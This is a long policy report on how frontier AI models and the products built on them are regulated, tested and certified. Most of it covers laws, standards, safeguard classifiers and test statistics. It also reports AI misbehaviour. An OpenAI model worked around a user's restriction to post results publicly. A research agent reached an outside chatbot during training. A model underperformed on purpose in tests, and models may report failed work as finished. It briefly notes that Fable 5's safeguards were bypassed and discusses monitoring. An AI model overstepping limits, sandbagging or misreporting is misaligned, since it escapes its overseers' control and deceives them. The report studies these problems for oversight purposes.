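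New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but the audit would not show how a customer's agent behaves, and the law does not require it to.

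A federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. The government can have access for up to 30 days, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Test results depend heavily on whether the government's testers run the unreleased model with the safeguards customers will get. Forrester's analysis, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, mentions the framework as a possible route for government visibility. As of early November, the administration had refused to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

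An episode in the same month shows how hard it is to regulate a model apart from its safeguards. After somebody found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, and that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) adds that the weights had not changed. The government had acted against two named models, but Anthropic addressed its concern about Fable by changing the safeguards around the model.

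### A certificate for management and an approval for a product

Companies that want their AI work certified often use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It applies to an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for developing or using AI. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. It must then assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide which controls to apply, run internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks that it does this.

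The auditor does not measure a refusal rate or a gap between groups, and the standard sets no limit for either. Suppose two recruitment firms apply for the certificate. One finds a gap of 12 percentage points in its interview rates, records the risk and changes the prompt. The other tests a short prompt that omits the employer's details, finds almost no gap and records that. Both could pass the audit, though the second firm's product might still be biased in use. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for checking for such problems, which has some value to a buyer, but it is not evidence of how any model behaves.

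Medical device regulation is much closer to testing a configuration. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage, and the photographs had to come from one model of camera. The evidence came from 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the setting where doctors were going to use the software. It detected 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild damage and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others.

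A specification this narrow makes sense because FairMedFM found that the same model often worked better for men on one collection of eye scans and better for women on another. A score for retinal photographs in general would not have shown this.

Manufacturers also need to update their software. A 2022 US law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each change, how it will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening device plans to retrain it for a second camera and commits to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 85% of cases in a fresh test set. If the FDA accepts the plan and the device passes, the maker can release it without a new application. The plan would not cover diagnosing a different disease, because that changes the intended use. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that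 go on learning. They do not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified and assessed at the start.

A general-purpose model has no such intended use, so nobody could approve one this way for everything its customers might do. The method suits a product built on the model, provided the product's manufacturer learns of every change the developer makes to the model.

### One model under two names

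Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A finding about one model therefore applies to the other only if the safeguards did not affect the result.

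| Finding | Does it hold for the other? |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark | Only as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 could do if someone got past its safeguards |
| Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request about hacking | No, because the safeguards on Mythos are more permissive |
| Fable 5.2 cheats less when the prompt mentions a benchmark | Probably, as long as no classifier steps in |
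| Mythos 5.2 helps with a harmless question about viruses | Not necessarily, because Fable 5.2 may block it |

Fable and Mythos can perform almost equally well on work outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The effect of safeguards can be larger. For the previous version, paddo calculates that cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score on a coding benchmark by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

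Inferring alignment from one to the other is harder. When Anthropic released version 5 in June, it had run its alignment assessment on Mythos and concluded that Fable would be similar, given the shared model. But when a classifier stopped Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. Let f be the share of sessions in which this happens. Then for any kind of misbehaviour

Fable's rate = (1 − f) × rate in sessions without fallback + f × rate in sessions with fallback.

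Anthropic reported that f was below 5% and that Mythos and Fable performed alike in the remaining sessions. On the same mix of sessions, their overall rates could therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points. This limit is reassuring for common behaviour but too loose to be useful for rare behaviour. If Mythos did something dangerous in one session in 10,000, Fable could do it hundreds of times as often and stay within the limit.

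Anthropic later tested the inference with the classifiers switched on, running about 720 simulated investigations per configuration, according to its system card for version 5.1. When Fable 5.1 fell back to another model, results were slightly worse on several measures because the replacement was less well aligned. The replacement was also less capable of helping with serious harm, so these regressions may matter little. The original inference was roughly right, but confirming it required testing the whole system.

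Even the two names do not identify exact configurations. The 5.1 card describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards, but in the audit above, Mythos ran with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. The card does state which name each test used, and most published scores lack even that information.

The share of requests that fall back also varies widely between customers around the 5% average. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biology laboratory's agent built on Fable 5 ran largely on Opus 4.8. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut these blocks by about 85%. If 60 of every 100 requests from the laboratory had been falling back, about 9 would have done so afterwards. A different model would then have answered about half of the laboratory's requests,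 although neither the laboratory nor Anthropic had changed any weights. A medical device maker would have had to check whether its approved plan covered such a change.

The product around a model can also affect estimates of what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2. The teams reported operational problems caused by particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily by the model, so the same weights might have helped them more with better software.

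### Who tests a customer's agent?

Suppose a German recruitment firm builds an agent on Fable 5.2 that reads applications and decides whom to interview. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds the system takes on those for the system. Anthropic, whose Irish company is the provider in Europe, must evaluate the model for systemic risks. From December 2027, the recruitment firm must assess the finished agent. An employer that buys the agent must follow the instructions for use, supervise it and watch for problems, but does not have to repeat the assessment. An employer that builds the same agent for its own use counts as the provider and must assess it.

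If the agent answers questions about deliveries instead, it is probably not high-risk. The firm has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not require anyone to test how the agent behaves. The same goes for most agents that a security team might build on Mythos 5.2, unless the agent is a safety component of something like a power grid. Anthropic's vetting determines who may use Mythos and does not establish that the resulting agent is safe. Some customers use Mythos only through Claude Security, a product in which Anthropic runs the model to look for flaws in code.

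In the United States, the three state laws on frontier developers don't require Anthropic's customers to do any testing, but other laws sometimes do. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit, which compares selection rates between groups. The audit examines the tool, regardless of who trained the model inside it.

The customer cannot simply reuse Anthropic's results either. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application. A company that builds directly on the model writes its own system prompt and may leave such instructions out.

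### For and against rules on models

One argument for regulating models is that very few companies make the most capable ones. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator can get to know 15 companies but could not inspect every agent their customers build.

Regulators can also require outside tests before release. The Code gives evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, which customers would never see. This makes it less likely that a safeguard will hide a dangerous ability during testing. But outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and the Code doesn't specify exactly how much is enough.

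Shared flaws are probably the best reason for laws and certificates to cover the model. If a model has learned to report failed work as finished, every agent built on it may do the same, and the developer can correct the flaw once for all of them. Fable 5's new classifier likewise protected every product that used Fable, and the companies that sold those products didn't have to do anything. A customer who discovers such a flaw usually cannot fix it and may not know that other customers have it too.

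The case against rules for models is that some risks depend on what happens after release. No developer could have predicted that adding text from Meta's careers page to a hiring prompt would open a gap of several points between Black and White candidates. Rules for models also depend on a threshold, and the drafters of the Code warned that 10²⁵ operations might soon stop identifying the most advanced models. A smaller model below any such threshold can still delete a customer's files if someone gives it the tools. And if developers do most of the testing, the companies that know the users best may have no part in it. Xia and Zhu warn that this can reduce accountability and let safety problems that affect users go unnoticed. They propose dividing evaluations among developers, deployers and the other companies in the supply chain.

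Rules for systems have their own weakness, which is cost. Thousands of small firms would have to test for bias or unsafe actions, and many lack the staff to do it well. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands on high-risk systems is partly justified here, and the EU's delay suggests that lawmakers shared this concern.

The evidence in the earlier sections supports testing the model for some kinds of harm and the product for others. Dangerous abilities are worth testing in the model, because an attacker will look for the configuration that works best. Fairness has to be tested in the product, because the prompt, the applicants and the pass mark all affect it. The EU's rules roughly match this division for hiring and other high-risk uses, but they leave out the ordinary office agent, which can read a company's email and make payments. The developer will have tested the model for catastrophic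 risks, but these rules do not require anyone to check whether the agent pays the wrong person or reports a failed payment as complete.

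## What testing would justify a certificate?

Someone who certifies a model as safe could mean that it cannot do a particular harmful thing, that it behaves acceptably in the configurations listed on the certificate, or that it will also behave acceptably in configurations nobody has built yet. Each claim needs different evidence, and a buyer who reads only "safe" cannot tell which one the issuer is making.

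### Certifying that a model cannot do something

Evaluators call the search for a model's strongest performance elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, warns that testers who skip this search can badly underestimate a model. Testers should score every model's answers by the same rules, but they may give each model the prompts and settings that suit it when they want to know what it can do. The guide asks them to record every change they try and its effect on the results. It also mentions the opposite error, overfitting, in which testers tune the setup so closely to one test that the score no longer reflects what the model can do elsewhere.

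The setup can matter a lot even for ordinary work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran GPT-4o on 15 customer service tasks in four scaffolds. The model completed 10 in one scaffold and 6 in another. Fifteen tasks is a small test, but a tester who had tried only the worse scaffold would have missed at least four tasks the model could do.

Failing to find a capability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let s be the chance that the testers would find it if it exists. After they fail,

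P(the model has it) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

If there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability nobody knows about, and testers would find such an ability 30% of the time, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 41%. If testers would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. To estimate how often testers would succeed, researchers could train several models to hide an ability they are known to have and count how often the testers find it. The estimate would be rough, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one nobody knows about.

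To raise s, testers need to switch off the safeguards, try several scaffolds, fine-tune the model and spend at least as much on computing as a likely attacker would. They also have to consider that a model may underperform on purpose, as Meta's Muse Spark did in Apollo's tests. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state assumptions such as "our elicitation was adequate" and defend them. An accurate certificate would report that testers with given skills and a given budget had not succeeded by a given date. It would also need an expiry date, because a better scaffold can make the same weights more capable.

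### Certifying listed configurations

To certify a listed configuration, the tester runs the product as customers will use it, with its own prompt, tools and safeguards. The tester doesn't need to search for the model's best performance.

Evaluators can rank complete systems quite reliably. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to nine agent benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. However, a certificate with a pass mark depends on the score itself. Scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a system that only just passes needs more testing.

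The tester should report a profile of results, because systems with similar overall scores can be good at different things. Mekky and colleagues combined 12 fairness tests into one score, giving three times as much weight to areas such as hiring and medicine as to chatbots and news summaries. Two of their models came out almost level. (Higher is fairer.)

| Model | Combined score, out of 100 | Recruitment, out of 1 | Court cases, out of 1 | Education, out of 1 |
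|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

An employer can ignore most of these columns, but the recruitment column matters a great deal. For an agent that screens applicants, a useful profile might include the gap in interview rates at the employer's own pass mark, the rate of unsafe tool calls and the share of legitimate work the agent declines. Singapore AISI also recommends checking whether an agent's actions match its account of them.

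The certificate should then name the changes that void it. Earlier sections of this report give reasons for at least the following.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or new weights under the same name | Training on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from about 1.5% to 23.4% |
| A new system prompt | GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another |
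| New tools or permissions | Eight open models all refused fewer harmful requests once they could see tools |
| A new scaffold | DeepSeek V3.2's score for truthfulness varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds |
| Changed safeguards | Looser biology filters on Claude Fable 5 changed which model answered some requests |
| A different group of users | Medical models that served men better on one collection of eye scans often served women better on another |

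A deployed configuration can change without the deployer's knowledge. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, avoids testing models inside commercial agent products because nobody can reproduce the score after the product updates. A certificate for a configuration therefore has to list version numbers, and it is worth little if the supplier can change the model or scaffold without notice.

Repeating every test after every edit would be wasteful. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators keep a regression set, a fixed collection of cases to rerun later. A deployer who corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt could rerun a few hundred stored cases, but one who gives the agent access to payments would need a new assessment. The issuer should decide in advance which changes require a new assessment, since the deployer will be tempted to call every change minor.

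### Certifying configurations that nobody has built

Nobody can test a future customer's product, but a tester can sample from existing ones. Suppose a share p of all configurations would fail the test. A randomly drawn configuration passes with probability 1 − p, and k of them all pass with probability

(1 − p)^k.

If 10% of configurations failed, the probability of 29 passes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A tester who sees 29 straight passes can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of configurations fail. With 28 passes, the probability is 5.2%, just above the 5% cutoff. The table also shows how many configurations the tester needs if the plan allows one failure.

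| Share of failures to rule out | Configurations needed if all must pass | Configurations needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans for 29 passes, sees a failure and then carries on to 46 has had two chances to succeed, so the real confidence is below 95%.

These numbers also assume that the test detects every bad configuration. If it wrongly passes one in five of them, a random configuration passes with probability 1 − 0.8p, and ruling out a 10% share of bad configurations takes 36 passes. The result is also a share of configurations, which may be very different from the share of users affected. If one bad configuration is a chat application with a hundred million users, most users may be affected.

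The hardest assumption to meet is that the sample is random. Testers use the configurations they can get, which are often their own. Fifty-nine rewordings of one chat prompt would meet the formula's required count, but they are closer to one configuration than to 59. If a tester samples only chatbots, all 59 could pass even though agents make up 20% of what customers build and every agent fails. The true failure share would then be at least 20%, although the tester had apparently ruled out a share of 5% or more. Chat tests cannot replace tests of agents, because a model's answers may not match what an agent built on it does.

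Adding test cases does not make up for a lack of variety in scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

A company that hosts a model could come closer to a random sample by drawing from the prompts and tool lists its customers use, with their permission. It could sample chatbots and agents separately, so that 59 passes in each group support a claim about that group. The results would still apply only to today's customers, and they would be weak evidence about attackers, who don't choose configurations at random.

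An average over many configurations can hide large changes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 Maverick less so, which barely changed the average. The same can happen within one model. If half of its configurations gain 15 points and the other half lose 15, the average stays the same, but a customer whose configuration lost 15 points has a much worse product than the certificate suggests. Requiring each sampled configuration to pass avoids this problem.

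### Safety cases

Test results alone rarely justify a strong promise, so engineers in some industries combine them with other evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. A good one also states its assumptions about how people will use the system.

Suppose the owner of an office agent that pays invoices claims that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong person. By the arithmetic above, supporting this claim at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 30,000 test payments without a mistake. If an employee has to approve every payment and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the agent itself has to make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 payments, and about 3,000 test payments without a mistake are enough.

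The argument depends on checkable assumptions. The test invoices must resemble real ones, and no other tool may let the agent pay without approval. The employee must also keep catching nine mistakes in ten, which is doubtful for someone who approves hundreds of correct payments a day. If the employee catches only half, the agent can make at most one mistake in 5,000 payments, and the owner needs about 15,000 faultless tests to show that. If this assumption is written down, the owner knows to check the approvals as well as the agent.

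OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now. It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it writes the safety case for its own product, so an outside reviewer needs enough access to challenge the case. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

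### A review before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, applies a similar idea to a model's whole development, which it divides into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

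| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages and source code | The model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

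The same weights can therefore pass one review and fail the next. OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so a model with doubtful alignment may still be acceptable at that stage if its isolation holds. Before staff can use a model for real work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier work with the company's coding agent. The model goes through further tests before release, including tests by outsiders if it is among the most capable.

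This rule is closer to certifying listed configurations than to certifying the model, which fits the evidence in this report. It is still the company's own rule, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The earlier reviews can cover OpenAI's own configurations, but the last review takes place before customers have built anything, so it cannot cover their configurations.

### Monitoring after release

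OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model designed to work alone for long periods, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one case, a user had told the model to share results only in the company's chat, but the task's instructions said to post them publicly, and the model worked around its restrictions to do so. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

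Even a well-designed test will miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one session in 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of catching it. A product with 100,000 sessions a day would produce about ten cases. Monitoring gives the company a chance to notice them if somebody has decided what to look for.

Detecting a failure is of limited use unless someone can stop it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot during training. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent kept working for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. An agent with access to payments could do a lot of damage in that time.

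Some failures can't be seen in any single session. An agent may have a good reason to reject one applicant, and a bias appears only when someone compares interview rates across hundreds of people. The developer usually doesn't know whom an employer interviewed, so the employer has to make that comparison. A certificate could require the comparison every month and lapse if the gap in rates exceeds the agreed limit. Singapore AISI likewise wants evaluators to use pre-release tests to decide how often to reassess a system and which events should trigger an earlier review.

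### Should testers fix the scaffold or vary it?

Several 2026 proposals concern the scaffold, and their advice differs mainly because they are designed to measure different things. *["LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target]* is a good place to start.

That 2026 paper recommends using the same or a matching scaffold for every candidate when comparing models, and letting each candidate use its own when comparing complete agents.

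*Claw-Eval* uses a single scaffold with no special code for any model, so no model can score higher because it received better software. But a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that every model it fine-tuned got worse in at least one scaffold the model had not trained in. The study recommends testing in several scaffolds by default.

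In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept either method if testers disclose the scaffold, which they call the harness. Their "Harness Card" lists details such as the tools, step limits, retry rules and the points where a person must approve an action. Testers who want to separate the effects of model and scaffold need to test at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds.

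The study ran three models in each of three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. This comparison favours the study's argument because the models chosen were already close on a public leaderboard. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped order when the scaffold changed, but some of the gaps were tiny. For example, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the simplest scaffold.

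To certify a claim about one product, testers need to run the model in that product's scaffold. If the claim covers products in general, they need to test the model in a varied sample of scaffolds. Using one fixed scaffold is useful for comparing models, as long as the certificate names it.

### Cost, skill and comparison

A deployer needs evidence only for the configuration it sells or uses, so it doesn't have to test every possible one. A developer who wants to promise something about all its customers' products has to do more testing, but it can always make a narrower promise if that is too much.

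Better planning also saves money. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running all nine of their benchmarks in full at over $47,000. Spreading the tasks more evenly gave comparable reliability for about $19,000, and using only 14 tasks per benchmark cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of about 0.71. These savings apply to ranking models. A tester trying to rule out a rare, serious failure can't cut the number of cases in the same way, which is a reason to spend most of the budget on the failures that would do the most harm.

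Small deployers may also lack the skill to test, but they can hire specialists. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that matched 17 companies that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A pilot this small does not establish that thousands of small firms could find or pay for such help. Developers could make testing easier by supplying test cases and mock tools, to which customers would add their own prompts and data. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators with few resources start with a small, focused sample and expand it if problems appear.

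Buyers need some way to compare models, which is the strongest reason to keep shared tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST seeking comments on a draft guide, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful when time, expertise or other resources are short. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. A buyer with 20 models to choose from could use such a ranking to pick three, then test them with its own prompt, tools and data.
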